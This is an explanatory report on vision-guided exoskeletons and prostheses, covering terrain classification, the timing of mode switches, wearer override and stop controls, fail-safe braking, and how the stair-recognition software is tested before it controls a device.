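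The method may miss a very large obstacle that fills most of the view, because too little floor is visible for the software to recognise it as an obstacle. The team therefore proposes measuring how much clear floor remains ahead and turning if there is too little. The same check could help at the top of a staircase, where the floor ends and the steps below may be out of sight.

In *Obstacle Feature Information-Based Motion Decision-Making Method for Obstacle-Crossing Motions*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used depth measurements to choose the steps of a rigid exoskeleton. They calculated two sets of leg movements in advance, one for shortening a step and one for crossing obstacles. All the movements had to stay within limits on joint angles, trunk lean and motor torque.

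While the exoskeleton walks, a depth camera at the waist measures the size and distance of any obstacle. If the obstacle is between 1 and 1.5 normal step lengths away, the controller shortens the next step. If it is close enough to cross and too high for a normal step, the controller calculates

step height = obstacle height + safety margin

step length = distance before obstacle + obstacle length + distance after obstacle

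The system then chooses a suitable crossing movement from the collection. With a normal step of 28 centimetres, the exoskeleton adjusted its approach from three starting distances between 1.14 and 1.26 metres. It also crossed four obstacles that were 3 to 8 centimetres high, lifting the foot 11 to 14 centimetres above their tops.

The camera overestimated the heights of the first two obstacles by about a centimetre, which increases the clearance. The paper lists the other two measured heights as 40 and 60 centimetres. These are probably misprints for 4 and 6, because the foot rose only 15 and 19 centimetres and still cleared the obstacles.

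Only one person wore the exoskeleton, with a helper beside them to prevent falls and another at the start and stop switch. The researchers plan to test it in darker places and with different people and walking patterns. The published decision method covers walking normally, shortening a step and crossing. It does not include stopping or asking the wearer when a measurement looks doubtful, which would be essential for use without helpers.

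### Choosing the moment to switch

Once the label has passed the other checks, the controller must also time the mode change. The experiments with deliberate errors showed that a change can disturb balance at one stage of a step and have little effect at another, so a controller can restrict changes to certain points in the step. In the obstacle-crossing exoskeleton, each movement starts in the position where the previous one ended, so the legs never have to move abruptly to a new position partway through a step.

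Restricting changes to one point in each step also removes some brief errors. A 30-centimetre step at 0.4 metres per second takes 0.75 seconds, so a wrong label that lasts 0.2 seconds has about a 27% chance of being present when the controller checks. However, a correct label may take effect almost a whole step late.

In *Delaying ambulation mode transition decisions improves accuracy of a flexible control system*, Simon, Ingraham and colleagues (2016) tested a 90-millisecond delay before deciding on a change of mode, with six above-knee amputees who wore a powered knee and ankle. The delay made the decisions more accurate, probably because the sensors recorded more of the new movement, which made it easier to distinguish from the old one.

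Such a delay would help less with a camera. At five frames a second, a new picture often doesn't arrive within 90 milliseconds. A wearer walking at 0.4 metres per second moves less than 4 centimetres in that time, so the view hardly changes.

The right moment to switch modes depends on the transition. In *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*, Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015) changed the mode by hand at different times while five able-bodied people and two amputees moved between terrains. They had earlier defined a critical moment for each kind of transition, and here they tested whether other moments would also work. A rigid exoskeleton approaching stairs has a stricter limit because it should switch to the higher foot path before the foot leaves the ground.

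Zhong's team expects that vision alone may not be enough to time the change precisely, and suggests adding muscle or depth sensors. Murray's team tested timing based on greyscale images alone, using a shin camera. A tenth of a second before the foot reached the first stair, the software predicted the moment of contact with an average error of 20 milliseconds. This prediction could help time the motor torque on landing, but it comes too late to choose a different foot path.

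The delays from the separate checks add up. The table assumes that the wearer takes two seconds to answer a question and that the exoskeleton keeps walking in the meantime.

| Stage | Longest time | Distance at 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Third matching frame at five frames a second | 0.60 s | 24 cm |
| Wearer's answer | 2.00 s | 80 cm |
| Next permitted point in the step | 0.75 s | 30 cm |
| Total | 3.35 s | 134 cm |

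If the classifier first recognises the stairs at two metres, 66 centimetres, or about two steps, remain when the checks finish. If it first recognises them at one metre, the exoskeleton would reach the stairs before the checks finish, so it would have to slow down or stop until they are done.

### Errors that pass several checks

The checks are much less effective when the same problem affects several of them. Suppose a confidence threshold, a vote and a depth check each let through 10% of wrong labels. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of wrong labels pass all three. But if 1% of wrong labels come from images that make all three checks fail, about 1.1% pass, or eleven times as many.

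Glare on a polished floor, for example, can hide a stair edge in the colour image and also disturb the depth measurement, especially if both come from one camera unit, as in Ramanathan's system. The next frames will probably show the same glare, so voting across frames will not correct the mistake. The error will also last until the next point in the step where a change is permitted.

A frozen video feed is even more misleading. If the software keeps receiving the last picture of an empty corridor, it may correctly label every frame as level ground, with high confidence, while the wearer walks towards a staircase. Voting and calibration cannot detect this because each picture looks normal and all the labels agree. The controller can check the time of each picture and compare the camera's apparent movement with an inertial sensor. If the picture stays still while the device moves, the controller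 should stop relying on the camera.

A camera that has slipped on its mount can cause similar trouble. Its images may show the classifier too much ceiling, while the depth software calculates distances from the wrong angle. An inertial sensor inside the camera can detect the tilt, but one elsewhere on the frame may not. Developers therefore have to test the checks together, with faults that affect several at once, because multiplying their separate error rates would make the exoskeleton look safer than it is.

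Even if every sensor correctly detects a staircase, the wearer may not want to climb it. Better calibration or depth measurement cannot correct a mistake about what the wearer intends, so the wearer still needs a way to refuse the switch to stair-climbing assistance.

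## How the wearer overrides the machine, and what a stop does

While Laschowski was a doctoral student, an interviewer from the magazine Tech Briefs asked him whether a user could take control if the exoskeleton did something dangerous. He replied that the user "will always have the ability to take over manual control", for example to stop or steer, according to the copy of the interview in MfgRobots' *AI-Powered Exoskeleton Legs Learn to Walk Independently*. Digital Trends' *Exoskeletons with autopilot* reports the same assurance.

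The interviewer had also asked how the user would control speed and stopping. Laschowski gave no details and said the team was concentrating on more accurate classification and control. The promise concerned a machine that did not yet exist, since connecting the classifier to motors was still the next phase of the project.

In an override, the wearer or a companion stops or replaces the action the controller has chosen. This works only if the wearer notices the mistake and operates a control before the wrong movement does harm. The exoskeleton must then respond without causing a fall itself, which is difficult when one foot is in the air.

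### Four ways to divide the decision

The wearer's part in a change of locomotion mode can range from making every choice to pressing an emergency stop.

| Arrangement | Mental effort | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer commands each change | High at every change of terrain | The wearer stops to choose, with no deadline | The wearer selects the wrong mode |
| The software proposes a change and the wearer confirms it | A short decision at each proposal | The time it takes to answer | The wearer says yes out of habit |
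| The software makes the change unless the wearer vetoes it | Little action but constant attention | None, apart from the time allowed for a veto | The veto comes too late or not at all |
| The software makes the change and the wearer can only stop the exoskeleton | Lowest in normal walking | None until something goes wrong | The stop upsets the wearer's balance |

If the wearer doesn't respond to a message, a veto system goes ahead with the action, while a confirmation system does not. Suppose the wearer fails to respond to one message in five. Out of 100 false stair reports, a veto system would act on the 20 that got no response, and a confirmation system would ignore them. But at 100 real staircases, a confirmation system would also get no response 20 times. Each time, the exoskeleton would have to stop short of the first step and wait, because if it kept walking, the wearer's foot would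 hit the riser.

If the classifier misses a staircase, the software won't propose or announce a change of mode, so the wearer has to notice the stairs and act without a prompt. A camera-guided exoskeleton therefore needs a stop control and a way to select modes by hand.

Developers can also mix the arrangements. The exoskeleton might slow down without permission when it detects possible stairs, since an unnecessary slowdown does little harm, but wait for the wearer's approval before it climbs. In Machine Design's *Optimizing Autonomous Control of Robotic Systems that Interact with Humans*, Laschowski describes a spectrum from fully manual to fully autonomous control and expects different people to prefer different points on it. This is more flexible than his earlier comparison with self-driving cars.

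His supervisor, John McPhee, compared automatic mode selection to an automatic gearbox, which lets the driver pay attention to the road instead of the clutch. But the driver still has a brake pedal, and an exoskeleton in the wrong mode could make its wearer fall, which is not a risk for a car in the wrong gear. McPhee also told Digital Trends that the group was replacing the manual controls for starting and stopping. For the wearer to be able to intervene, at least the stop control has to stay.

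Some consumer devices already divide control between the software and the wearer. In *This wearable $2,000 AI exoskeleton wants to turn your legs into hybrid hardware*, Jacobs describes the Hypershell X Ultra S, a hip device for hikers. Its software adjusts the assistance to the wearer's stride, but the wearer sets the level in a phone app and has to switch modes manually before going downhill. During quick stops and changes of direction, the device can feel as if something else has briefly taken over.

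### Controls, and who cannot use them

A joystick gives the wearer continuous control over direction. Wandercraft's home exoskeleton Eve has one, according to Kardoudi. *Exoskeleton rehabilitation robot training for balance and lower limb function* describes a control lever and a panel on the REX exoskeleton from New Zealand. Both machines balance themselves, so the wearer has a hand free for the controls, which someone walking on crutches does not.

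A joystick also excludes some people with paralysed hands. Wandercraft's *A new way to move* says Eve is for adults with a spinal cord injury at any level, provided they can operate the controller. An injury high in the neck often weakens the hands and arms as well as the legs, so some of the people who most need an exoskeleton that doesn't require crutches may be unable to steer it unless the manufacturer adapts the controls.

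A wrist remote suits planned changes better than emergencies. According to Innolitics (2014), wearers of the first ReWalk cleared in the United States used a wireless wrist unit to choose between standing, walking and sitting. Pressing a button on one wrist requires the other hand, so a crutch user has to stand still first. The crutch-mounted buttons on ReWalk 7 remove that problem for anyone with a working thumb and a firm grip, but a person who stumbles may drop the crutch and lose access to the stop button.

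ReWalk's tilt sensor gives the wearer another way to control the exoskeleton. Each leg swings only when the wearer tips their trunk, so they confirm every step without using their hands. This method cannot stop a swing that has already begun, and the software has to distinguish a deliberate lean from a stumble, which also tips the trunk. People who cannot control their trunk muscles cannot use it.

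Body movements can also select a mode. The wearer of an Ottobock Genium, a commercial prosthetic knee, makes the knee bend quickly for a stair or an obstacle by moving the hip backwards at the start of the swing, when it would naturally move forwards. An unusual movement is hard to make by accident, but it takes deliberate thought, which is difficult in an emergency.

Other systems infer what the wearer wants from remaining muscle activity, eye movements or brain activity (Kirchner and Bütefür, 2022, *Towards Bidirectional and Coadaptive Robotic Exoskeletons for Neuromotor Rehabilitation*). Signals from arm muscles could replace those from paralysed leg muscles, but a crutch user's arm muscles already work at every step and would tense further in a stumble. Eye movements are fast, but people often look at stairs they don't intend to climb.

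Brain signals could in principle let people who can use neither their hands nor their trunk control an exoskeleton. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), and software looks for patterns that mean "walk" or "stop". A post on the engineering site element14 describes an early system that started and stopped a robotic walking aid this way, with a delay of 5 to 7 seconds. Its testers were able-bodied. A community post is weak evidence for an exact figure, but if the delay is roughly right, a wearer moving at 0.4 metres per second would travel 2 to 2.8 metres before the legs stopped.

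Error-related potentials, a faster brain signal, are small changes in the EEG that appear a few hundred milliseconds after a person notices a mistake, including one made by a machine. The wearer would only have to notice the error, not form a command. These signals are hard to detect because software has to find one small signal among many others, and walking adds electrical noise from muscles and moving cables.

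The rarity of errors makes this harder, as it does for stair detection. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and the software recognises 80% of the brain's reactions to them but also reports an error on 5% of the correct steps:

true reports = 10 × 0.80 = 8

false reports = 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50

Only about one report in seven is true. If each report stopped the exoskeleton, most stops would be unnecessary, and some might be dangerous. The signal would be more useful for triggering a mild response, such as slowing down or asking the wearer. It also cannot appear until the wearer has noticed something, and a wearer who cannot feel their legs may notice late.

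### The companion

Exoskeletons for home use rely on a second person who can intervene. Eve's companion must stay within arm's reach while the wearer walks, and helps the wearer out of the device if anything goes wrong. The two train together in five sessions of about two hours each, which include emergency procedures. The companion must also pass a physical test to show they can keep hold of the device if the wearer loses balance. Kardoudi reports that Eve has a handle at the back for the caregiver.

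In clinics, someone other than the wearer may hold the main controls. With Ekso, a rehabilitation exoskeleton, the physical therapist uses a handheld interface to choose the settings and start steps, while the patient balances with a cane, crutches or a walker (Innolitics, 2016). The therapist can watch the floor and the patient's posture at the same time, but starts each step without being able to feel whether the patient is losing balance.

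If both the wearer and a companion have controls, the designers need a rule for conflicting commands. A sensible rule lets either person stop the exoskeleton but only the wearer start it again, so that a companion's mistake does not make the wearer walk. This rule requires a stop that is safe at any moment.

A companion who walks behind the wearer may not see the first step of a descending staircase. After weeks without an incident, a companion may also watch less closely.

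The requirement keeps many people from walking at all. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* reports on the trial in which veterans took so few steps at home. Among its 161 participants, those who had an exoskeleton as well as a wheelchair for four months did not differ significantly in mental or physical health from those who had only a wheelchair. According to Exoskeleton Report, participants left the exoskeleton unused mainly because they lacked a companion. The paper recommends safe changes to the devices that would reduce the need for one.

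Better environment recognition might be one such change. But a manufacturer that removed the companion because the camera seemed reliable would also remove a person who can catch the camera's errors. Evidence from supervised walking would not show whether walking without a companion was safe unless it included how often the companion had to step in.

### Showing the next movement in advance

The wearer can veto a movement early only if they know it is coming. Lifeward staff and researchers at Tel Aviv University propose a framework for a ReWalk exoskeleton in which the wearer has augmented-reality glasses, which add text or graphics to the view of the room. Curtis and colleagues plan to display the system's estimate of what the wearer intends and what the exoskeleton will do next.

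A stereo camera measures the distance, height and approach angle of the stairs. Motion sensors in a crutch and a smartwatch detect when the wearer is about to change activity. The controller combines this information to choose the motor commands. The framework was published as a poster, which reports no tests of whether wearers notice the messages or respond in time.

Displaying the two items separately would help the wearer tell different mistakes apart. If the glasses show "wants to climb" when the wearer only wants to stand near the stairs, the software has inferred the wrong intention. If they show "step up" on a flat floor, the camera or the classifier is wrong.

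A missed staircase is harder to display. If the glasses show messages only when the camera detects something, an empty display could mean that the floor is clear or that the software failed to detect the stairs. The display could instead always show the current mode and the software's estimate of how much clear floor is ahead. A wearer who saw "level walking, clear for three metres" at the edge of a staircase would know at once that something was wrong.

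Messages in the glasses can also distract the wearer or cover the step they need to see. A tone or a vibration leaves the view clear but conveys less. For someone without feeling in the legs, the vibration has to be on the arm or upper body.

### Sharing control within a single step

A newer approach avoids separate commands by letting the camera and the wearer control different parts of the same step. *Environment-Aware and Human-Cooperative Swing Control for Lower-Limb Prostheses in Diverse Obstacle Scenarios* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for a powered artificial knee and ankle. A depth camera on the leg records the ground just before the foot lifts off. The software measures the height of any obstacle and its distance from the toe, then adds a one-centimetre safety margin to the height.

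During the swing, the speed of the knee depends on the speed of the wearer's hip:

knee speed = *k* × hip speed

At first, *k* is the knee bend still needed to clear the obstacle, divided by the hip movement left before the toe reaches the obstacle. If the knee has to bend 30° more while the hip swings forward 10°, the knee turns three times as fast as the hip. Once the toe is high enough, the controller keeps it there until the heel has passed below the hip, then straightens the knee for landing.

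The wearer, not the controller, decides where the foot lands, by how far they move forward and when they lower the hip. They can step over a box or onto it without telling the software which. Some earlier controllers fixed the leg's final position in advance, which ruled out this choice.

Three people without amputations tested the prosthesis with an adapter, lightly holding the handrails of a treadmill moving at 0.7 metres per second. They stepped over boxes more than 150 times and onto a box more than 30 times, and every attempt succeeded if the camera had the box in view at take-off. For the first 300 milliseconds their hips moved much as in level walking, while the knee bent to about 80° instead of 60°. The camera-based part of the controller therefore lifted the foot without any special effort from the wearer.

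On rare occasions the box was beyond the camera's one-metre range, so the controller assumed level ground and the toe hit the box late in the swing. The participants' control over the landing did not make up for the missed obstacle.

The wearer's authority is also deliberately limited. A person's hip may stop moving briefly near the end of the swing, and a knee that followed it would freeze in the air. The controller therefore uses the highest hip speed recorded since the landing phase began, so the knee keeps preparing to land even if the hip hesitates.

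Most amputees can move the hip on the prosthetic side, so the method could suit them, but Xing and colleagues caution that they may feel unsafe with it and reject it. It might also suit exoskeleton wearers with weak but working hips. People whose legs are completely paralyzed cannot make the hip movement, so they need another way to override the machine.

### Whether a veto arrives in time

A single step allows little time. In the treadmill experiment, the swing averaged 0.61 seconds in level walking, 0.64 seconds when participants stepped onto a box and 0.81 seconds when they stepped over one.

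Braking studies give an idea of how fast people can correct a machine they are supervising. In a 2000 review of such studies, Marc Green concluded that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to move a foot to the brake when they fully expect the signal. They take about 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds for a complete surprise.

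| Situation | Reaction time | In a level swing of 0.61 s | In a step over an obstacle, 0.81 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected signal | 0.70 s | 0.09 s too late | 0.11 s to spare |
| Unexpected but common signal | 1.25 s | 0.64 s too late | 0.44 s too late |
| Surprise | 1.50 s | 0.89 s too late | 0.69 s too late |

A thumb already resting on a button can press it sooner than a foot can change pedals. In laboratory tests, people waiting for a single signal press a button in about a quarter of a second. But the wearer also needs time to see that a step is going wrong. If that takes 0.3 seconds and pressing takes another 0.25, only 0.06 seconds of the level swing remain for the motors to respond. In the earlier example of a missed staircase, the foot could hit the riser after 0.3 seconds, before the wearer had pressed the button.

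Even at a slower walking speed, the wearer does not have time to veto a step before it ends. Eve walks at 0.25 metres per second, according to Kardoudi. At that speed, the 30-centimetre step from the earlier examples takes 1.2 seconds, which is still less than the reaction time to an unexpected signal.

Slow walking helps if the warning comes before the step begins. The table assumes a surprised wearer who takes 1.5 seconds to react and an exoskeleton that may have to wait up to 0.75 seconds before it can change mode.

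| Walking speed | Distance during the reaction | Distance including the wait | Time available if stairs appear 2 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 38 cm | 56 cm | 8.0 s |
| 0.40 m/s | 60 cm | 90 cm | 5.0 s |
| 0.70 m/s | 105 cm | 158 cm | 2.9 s |

At all three speeds, a warning two metres ahead gives the wearer enough time to veto. A warning half a metre ahead is too late even at Eve's speed. The Tread system's average warning of 1.46 seconds would be slightly too short for a surprised wearer. However, that figure comes from healthy people, and a slow exoskeleton would give more warning at the same viewing distance.

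The software can give early warning only of terrain it has detected. If the classifier misses the stairs, the wearer has to notice them, so the wearer has to keep watching the floor even though the machine usually handles the terrain correctly.

People are not good at watching for rare events. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Seeing a robot make mistakes does not always make people cautious. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, all 26 participants followed a guide robot during a simulated fire alarm, although half of them had seen it navigate badly minutes before.

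Those experiments involved a dull laboratory task and a short emergency, so they may exaggerate the problem for someone whose own balance is at stake. By McPhee's argument, a wearer who no longer has to operate menus may instead see more of the surroundings. Only observing wearers over weeks of use could show which effect is larger. Until then, developers shouldn't count on the wearer to catch every staircase the machine misses.

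### Why a stop can cause a fall

An exoskeleton that stops in mid-swing leaves the wearer on one foot while the body is still moving forward. By the pendulum formula used earlier for a trip, the wearer can remain standing without help only if the front of the supporting foot is at least 8 centimetres ahead of the body's centre of mass at 0.25 metres per second, 13 at 0.4 and 22 at 0.7. A slow machine with motorised ankles can therefore sometimes hold its position in the middle of a step, though the wearer would also have to stay balanced from side to side on one leg. The machine would topple forward at higher speeds, or late in the step when the body has moved past the front of the foot.

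Cutting the power is worse, because the wearer's knees can give way if the joints go slack. A free drop of half a metre takes about 0.32 seconds and ends at about 3.1 metres per second. Friction in the gears would slow the drop somewhat, but a button that simply disconnected the battery would not be a safe stop for a person who can't hold themselves up.

A safe state is one the device can enter after a fault or a stop without causing harm. Developers can have the device hold the legs in position, finish the step so that both feet are on the ground, or lower the wearer in a controlled way. The best choice depends on the error that made the wearer press the stop button.

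| The foot is | Holding position | Finishing the step | Lowering the wearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to hit a stair the camera missed | Ends the motor's forward movement, but the body keeps moving | Drives the toe into the riser | May bring the wearer down on the edge of the step |
| In the air beyond the top of a staircase | Gives the wearer a chance to lean back | Commits the wearer's weight to a floor that is not there | Risks a fall down the stairs |
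| Too high, because of a false stair on flat ground | Leaves the wearer on one leg | Usually safest, if the foot goes down to the real floor | Safer than a fall, but unnecessary |

Pressing a single stop button does not indicate which of these situations the wearer has seen. Force sensors in the foot and the load on the motors may reveal a toe pressed against a riser, and the controller could then draw the foot back. Over a descending staircase, the foot meets nothing, so the controller has to infer the danger from the missing contact. In both cases, the signal arrives after the wrong step has begun.

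One possible design gives the wearer one command to pause in the nearest stable position with both feet down and another to sit. But the wearer would then have to choose between the two commands in an emergency, when they are least able to do so. A controller could instead slow down as soon as it detects possible stairs, so that any later stop starts from a safer speed.

Training can reduce the danger too. In *Training Persons with Spinal Cord Injury to Ambulate Using a Powered Exoskeleton*, participants practise stopping on command. Sitting down safely also takes preparation that a fall doesn't allow. In the protocol, a trainer puts a chair behind the wearer and someone activates the sit mode, which begins after five seconds. The wearer uses the delay to move the crutches back, then leans forward as the device sits.

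### Locked knees, braked joints and a gradual descent

Fail-safe modes are common in medical exoskeletons. According to FDA slides, early devices from ReWalk, Parker Hannifin and Ekso all have one for loss of balance or a malfunction. The manufacturers handle a loss of power in different ways.

When Ekso loses power, its knees lock and its hips stay free. The locked knees prevent a collapse, and the wearer can remain standing by steadying the trunk with the walking aid. This suits a clinic where a therapist is present to help the wearer sit. However, the wearer cannot easily walk away, and a power loss in mid-swing would still leave one foot off the ground.

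The 2014 ReWalk had a "graceful collapse" feature that lowers the wearer, and the ReWalk P6.0 kept it, according to Innolitics (2020). An Innolitics summary of the safety tests lists a self-check at startup, software limits on the joint angles and an alarm when about 15 minutes of battery life remain. If the main computer fails, the device falls back to manual control.

Manual control would also be a sensible fallback if the exoskeleton's camera fails. Switching to it is straightforward while the wearer is standing still. If the camera fails mid-step, the lower levels of control would have to bring the foot safely to the ground before handing over, because a wearer who suddenly gets control can't guide a leg that is already moving.

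A motor can slow a collapse without a battery. A patent listed by the USPTO (2025), the US patent office, describes a method for use after a power, electrical, software or mechanical fault. A circuit connects the motor's positive and negative terminals through a path of low electrical resistance. As the wearer's weight bends the joint, it turns the motor, which then acts as a generator. The resulting current produces a torque that resists the movement:

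braking torque = *N*² × *k*² × *ω* / *R*

Here *N* is the gear ratio, *k* the motor constant, *ω* the joint speed and *R* the circuit resistance. In a hypothetical motor with *N* = 100, *k* = 0.1 newton-metres per ampere and *R* = 0.5 ohms, the braking torque is 200 newton-metres for each radian per second. If body weight loads the knee with 100 newton-metres, the joint settles at a speed of 0.5 radians (about 29°) per second and takes about three seconds to bend by 90°.

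This brake's torque falls to zero when the joint stops moving, so it can lower a wearer but can't hold them up. It also doesn't keep the wearer upright on the way down. They could tip sideways, so a companion would need to guide the descent.

Eve also has brakes that lower the wearer if the power runs out, according to Kardoudi. This matters more for a self-balancing exoskeleton than for one used with crutches, because its motors make continual small corrections to keep the body over the feet. Once they stop, locked knees alone would not keep it balanced.

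Wandercraft's restrictions on where people can use Eve make the descent safer. The company allows it only on firm, dry, level surfaces, indoors or in places such as a patio or balcony, and excludes stairs, ramps and crowded areas. It also forbids crossing a public street because the exoskeleton walks too slowly, although the low speed gives the wearer more time to react indoors.

All these fail-safes respond to a loss of power or balance, or to a fault in the machine. Misclassifying the terrain causes none of these until the foot hits the riser or misses the floor, so a camera-guided exoskeleton needs a stop that the wearer can trigger before then.

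Stairs are the hardest place to stop safely. Halfway up a flight, lowering the wearer could send them down the steps, and holding the legs in mid-swing leaves them on one foot. The least dangerous response is probably to bring both feet onto firm treads, lock the knees and wait for the companion, with the wearer's hand on the rail. This is no longer possible if the foot has already missed the tread.

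## Testing the vision software before it controls a device

A wearer often has no time to stop a wrong step, so developers need to find the vision software's mistakes before its labels control the motors. They can find many of these mistakes with open-loop tests, in which the software labels images but does not control a device. In closed-loop tests, the labels control a device that a person is wearing.

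### The usual order of tests

Research groups usually begin with stored images, then try a wearable prototype on healthy people, and finally test a complete device on patients. The ExoNet and StairNet researchers trained their networks on stored images, then ran the networks on a phone and on a pair of smart glasses. Laschowski described connecting the software to motors as the next phase. Kurbis and colleagues do not describe a clinical stage.

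Testing vision software before it controls a device is a research norm. Ethics committees review individual experiments on people, and regulators judge the evidence for a finished product, but neither appears to require this order. Teams working with other kinds of sensor follow a similar order. In *Hybrid EEG–EMG intention decoding for real-time triggering of a lower-limb exoskeleton*, researchers used brain and muscle recordings from 50 healthy adults to develop software that detects the intention to move. Seven able-bodied volunteers then wore an exoskeleton that responded to their brain and muscle signals.

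### Stored images and leaked frames

A high score on stored images means little if the test images are almost the same as the training images. Researchers call this overlap data leakage.

The StairNet team first divided its pictures between the training and test sets at random. The pictures came from video at five frames per second, so at an ordinary walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, neighbouring frames are only 24 centimetres apart. About 89.5% of the pictures went into the training set. For a test picture with a neighbour on each side, the chance that at least one of the two was in the training set is

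1 − (1 − 0.895)² ≈ 0.99

Nearly every test picture therefore had a close copy among the training pictures. A network can label such a picture correctly by memorizing that particular staircase, which would not help it label a new one.

When Kurbis and colleagues assigned whole videos to either the training set or the test set, the first network's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.2%. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 2.8%, or from 578 errors to about 1,010 in a test of 36,085 pictures.

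The later StairNet model that scored 98.8% had the same problem, because the team tested it on the random split. The team also trained it on unlabelled ExoNet frames, some of which may have come from the same videos as the test pictures. Its score is therefore not comparable with the 97.2%.

Splitting by video also leaves some overlap between the training and test pictures. One man recorded all of ExoNet, so both sets share the same camera height and way of walking. A stricter test would use wearers, buildings and cameras that were absent from the training data. The network's accuracy would probably be lower on that test, and closer to what a new user would experience.

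The scoring method can matter even more than the split. One StairNet network labelled five frames at a time. It scored 70.7% when the team compared its whole sequence of labels with the correct sequence, and 97.3% when they compared only one label per sequence. A controller that acted on every label would probably perform closer to the lower figure.

### Fast on a phone, slow on smart glasses

On an iPhone, the first StairNet network labelled a picture in 2.75 milliseconds. The team timed it on a pre-recorded video of stairs so that changes in the camera's input would not affect the result. This makes the comparison between phones fair, but the measurement excludes the time the camera takes to record a picture and the time the label takes to reach the motors. At five frames per second, a new picture arrives every 200 milliseconds, so the network accounts for very little of the delay.

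The smart glasses were much slower. Their small, low-power processor, a Raspberry Pi Pico W, took an average of 1.47 seconds to read and label an image, even though the network was smaller and the images were only 96 pixels square. The team had retrained the network on 7,250 images from head-mounted cameras and reports an accuracy of 98.2%. That figure appears to come from stored images, not from people walking in the glasses.

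A wearer walking at 0.4 metres per second covers 59 centimetres in the time the glasses take to produce one label, and 1.76 metres if the controller waits for three matching labels. If stairs first appear two metres ahead, the wearer is then 24 centimetres from them, less than one step. Kurbis and colleagues acknowledge that the delay could rule out real-time control. Newer systems such as Tread are much faster.

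An average can also hide occasional long delays, for example when a processor overheats or is also running other tasks. A wearer could reach the stairs during one of these delays, so developers should report the slowest results as well as the average. *Two-Stage Personalized Gait Phase Estimation in Stroke Survivors During Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking* (2026), which estimates step timing without a camera, reports the average, 99th percentile and maximum time that its software took to adapt to a patient.

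Even with fast hardware and a clean split between training and test data, the StairNet results are still open-loop, meaning that the models did not control a device. Kurbis and colleagues state that they did not analyse how their models perform in the real world.

### What an open-loop test cannot show

Wearing an exoskeleton changes what the camera records. A wearer on crutches often leans forward, which tilts a chest camera toward the floor. When the camera in the earlier example, mounted 1.3 metres high, is level, it records the floor starting about 3.6 metres ahead. If it tips down by 15°, it records the floor starting about 1.9 metres ahead but cuts off the upper part of a distant staircase.

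Once the classifier's labels control the device, they also affect which images the camera records next. Suppose the classifier mistakes a one-metre strip of tiles for stairs. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second crosses the strip in about four frames, and the error ends. An exoskeleton moving at 0.4 metres per second would record 12 or 13 frames of it. If the false label made the exoskeleton stop, the tiles would stay in view and the label might never change. A test on stored video would count the same mistake as a brief error.

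Wearers also change how they walk in response to the device. Wu and Stirling (2024), in *Emergent Gait Strategies Defined by Cluster Analysis When Using Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms*, measured this with 22 able-bodied people who wore a powered exoskeleton on each ankle. They walked on a treadmill at 1.2 metres per second and aimed each stride at a marked target. At random, the exoskeleton gave no push for one stride, then returned gradually to full assistance. This error occurred in 0%, 2%, 5%, 7% or 10% of strides, depending on the trial.

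The researchers analysed only the strides on which the exoskeleton worked normally, yet 18 of the 22 participants changed how they walked between trials. Many bent the hip or ankle further and used their muscles more, probably because they expected another error. This extra muscle use defeated the device's purpose of saving effort.

The order of the trials also mattered. Eleven of the 22 participants started with the 10% error rate, and ten of them still walked with extra hip or ankle movement after errors had become rare. Wu and Stirling recommend keeping error rates below 5% to 7%, though the limit may be lower if errors affect balance or foot clearance. The errors in their study only withheld help, whereas a device that selects the wrong locomotion mode can move the leg the wrong way.

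### A hip exosuit that acts on its labels

Some teams have already used vision software to control light devices. In *Environment-based Assistance Modulation for a Hip Exosuit via Computer Vision*, Tricomi, Mossini and colleagues (2022) used a webcam on the belt to control a 3.6-kilogram exosuit that helps lift the thighs. They trained the classifier on 10,500 pictures, 5,000 of them from ExoNet, to recognise level ground, upward stairs and downward stairs.

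The controller could change the assistance only once per step, when the thigh was furthest back and the motors were applying no torque. It added up each label's confidence scores from the previous step and chose the label with the highest total. That label set the strength of the assistance, while motion sensors on the thighs set its timing. A wrong label would therefore give the wearer too much or too little help, but it could not force the foot onto a new path.

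Seven healthy people, with an average age of 25, walked a 250-metre route with 88 stairs. In random order, each walked it once with the exosuit switched off, once with the same assistance everywhere, and once with assistance that depended on the camera. A portable breath analyser measured their energy use. The table shows how much each type of assistance reduced energy use compared with wearing the exosuit switched off.

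| Terrain | Classification accuracy | Energy saved, same assistance everywhere | Energy saved, camera-based assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward stairs | 85.6% | 10.1% | 19.6% |
| Level ground | 97.6% | 9.4% | 14.7% |
| Downward stairs | 91.1% | 8.1% | 17.1% |
| Whole route | not given | 8.4% | 15.7% |

The camera nearly doubled the reduction in energy use over the whole route. However, the energy figures come from only six people, because one participant became tired. The reduction would probably be smaller compared with wearing no exosuit, since the participants carried its weight in all three conditions.

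The level-ground result also warrants some caution. The controller was set to give the same assistance there with and without the camera, yet the savings differed by about five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tricomi and colleagues suggest that an easier climb left people less tired on the level stretch that followed.

The accuracy reported in the paper is actually precision. About one in seven steps that the software labelled as upward stairs was something else. Precision does not count the stairs that the software missed.

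The classifier was much less accurate at transitions between terrains. For the steps just before and just after each change, its accuracy was 46% going onto upward stairs, 68% going onto downward stairs and 57% coming off either. The published averages are consistent with about 28 steps for each type of transition. If the sample was that small, the true accuracy going onto upward stairs could be anywhere from about 30% to 65%.

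None of the seven participants lost their balance, which is encouraging for a light device worn by healthy people. But with so few participants, the share of users who would lose their balance on such a route could be as high as 35%. The same transition accuracy would be unacceptable in a rigid exoskeleton, because the device could be in the wrong mode for about half of the steps a user takes around the foot of a staircase.

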